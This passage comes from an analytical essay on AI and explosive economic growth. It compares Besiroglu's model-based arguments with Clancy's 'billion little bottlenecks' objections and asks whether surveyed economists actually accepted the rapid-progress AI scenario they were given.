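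By their definition, growth is explosive if output rises about sixfold in ten years. With 75% of tasks automated and the existing stock of machines, GATE's elasticity allows output to rise at most tenfold if workers can move to other tasks and fourfold if they can't. With an elasticity of a third, the limit is about fourfold if they can move and 1.6-fold if they can't. Besiroglu's claim therefore depends on both the higher elasticity and mobile workers, or on a good deal of extra investment.

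Clancy doubts that AI would get through even that many tasks quickly, because he expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow, and diseases take time to progress in a clinical trial. Robots may not be ready. An apprentice plumber learns things on the job that nobody has written down, and an AI might have to learn them at the same speed. People still pay for live concerts when they could hear better recordings for free. Some intelligence also goes into contests that add little to output, such as lawsuits or competing advertising campaigns, where smarter software on both sides may give neither an advantage.

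He argues that these obstacles add up, without claiming that any one of them would be enough. If explosive growth required overcoming five separate obstacles, each with a 70% chance of being overcome, the chance of overcoming all five would be about 17%, which is inside his range. This calculation assumes that the obstacles are independent, though. AI good enough to build excellent robots would probably also be good at designing clinical trials, so overcoming one obstacle would make overcoming the others more likely.

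Besiroglu responds to several of the obstacles individually. Engineers could test many rocket designs at the same time, and simulations could replace some experiments. On regulation, he quantifies the argument that cheaper training makes bans hard to enforce. The cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60% a year, so a $100 million training run would cost about $10,000 ten years later. Clancy finds many of these replies speculative. He also points out that the argument about regulation assumes AI is already powerful enough to change politics, which is part of what they disagree about.

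Clancy's final objection concerns the models themselves. Economists choose simplifications that do little harm near historical experience, and nobody knows which of them would fail at 20% growth. He also argues that if reasoning is too weak to predict how a new technology will change the world, then a technology that supplies more reasoning may change the world less than people expect. This second argument is weaker, because AI that runs laboratories and factories could also learn from results. Besiroglu ended by saying that anything from 25% to 75% would be a reasonable probability. The bottom of that range is only five percentage points above the top of Clancy's.

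### Did the economists accept the scenario?

Several of Clancy's bottlenecks, such as unready robots and missing training data, are limits on what AI can do. If the surveyed economists expected similar limits, some may have forecast growth for a weaker AI than the survey described. Karger and colleagues report that respondents who departed from the scenario's wording mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. That change alone could greatly lower growth.

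The economists' other forecasts suggest that they expected people to remain essential. With rapid progress, the median economist expected 55% of American adults still to be in the labour force in 2050, and unemployment to be only 6%. The median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. In that scenario, AI would by 2050 have been as cheap and reliable as people at most tasks for twenty years. Some economists also thought a mass exit from work could reduce GDP, which makes sense only if machines can't fully replace the people who leave.

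The survey described AI in 2030 but asked about growth in the late 2040s, and fifteen more years of progress would presumably make such a system much better. An economist who forecast 3.5% either ignored that progress or expected it to make little difference to growth. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to them.

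A forecast of 3.5% growth doesn't prove that the economists ignored the scenario, because "most tasks" leaves some for people. The growth rates they expected under rapid progress would make the economy about 40% larger by 2050 than the rates they expected under slow progress. To produce that gain, unlimited AI would have to do about 65% of all tasks with an elasticity of a third and workers who can't move, but only 19% with GATE's elasticity and mobile workers. The first assumptions imply that the economists expect AI to take over most of the work within twenty years, while the second imply that they expect firms and governments to leave most of its abilities unused.

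The modellers may err in the other direction. GATE and Davidson's simulations leave out obstacles that the economists may have overrated, such as hospitals that wait for a regulator and customers who insist on dealing with a person.
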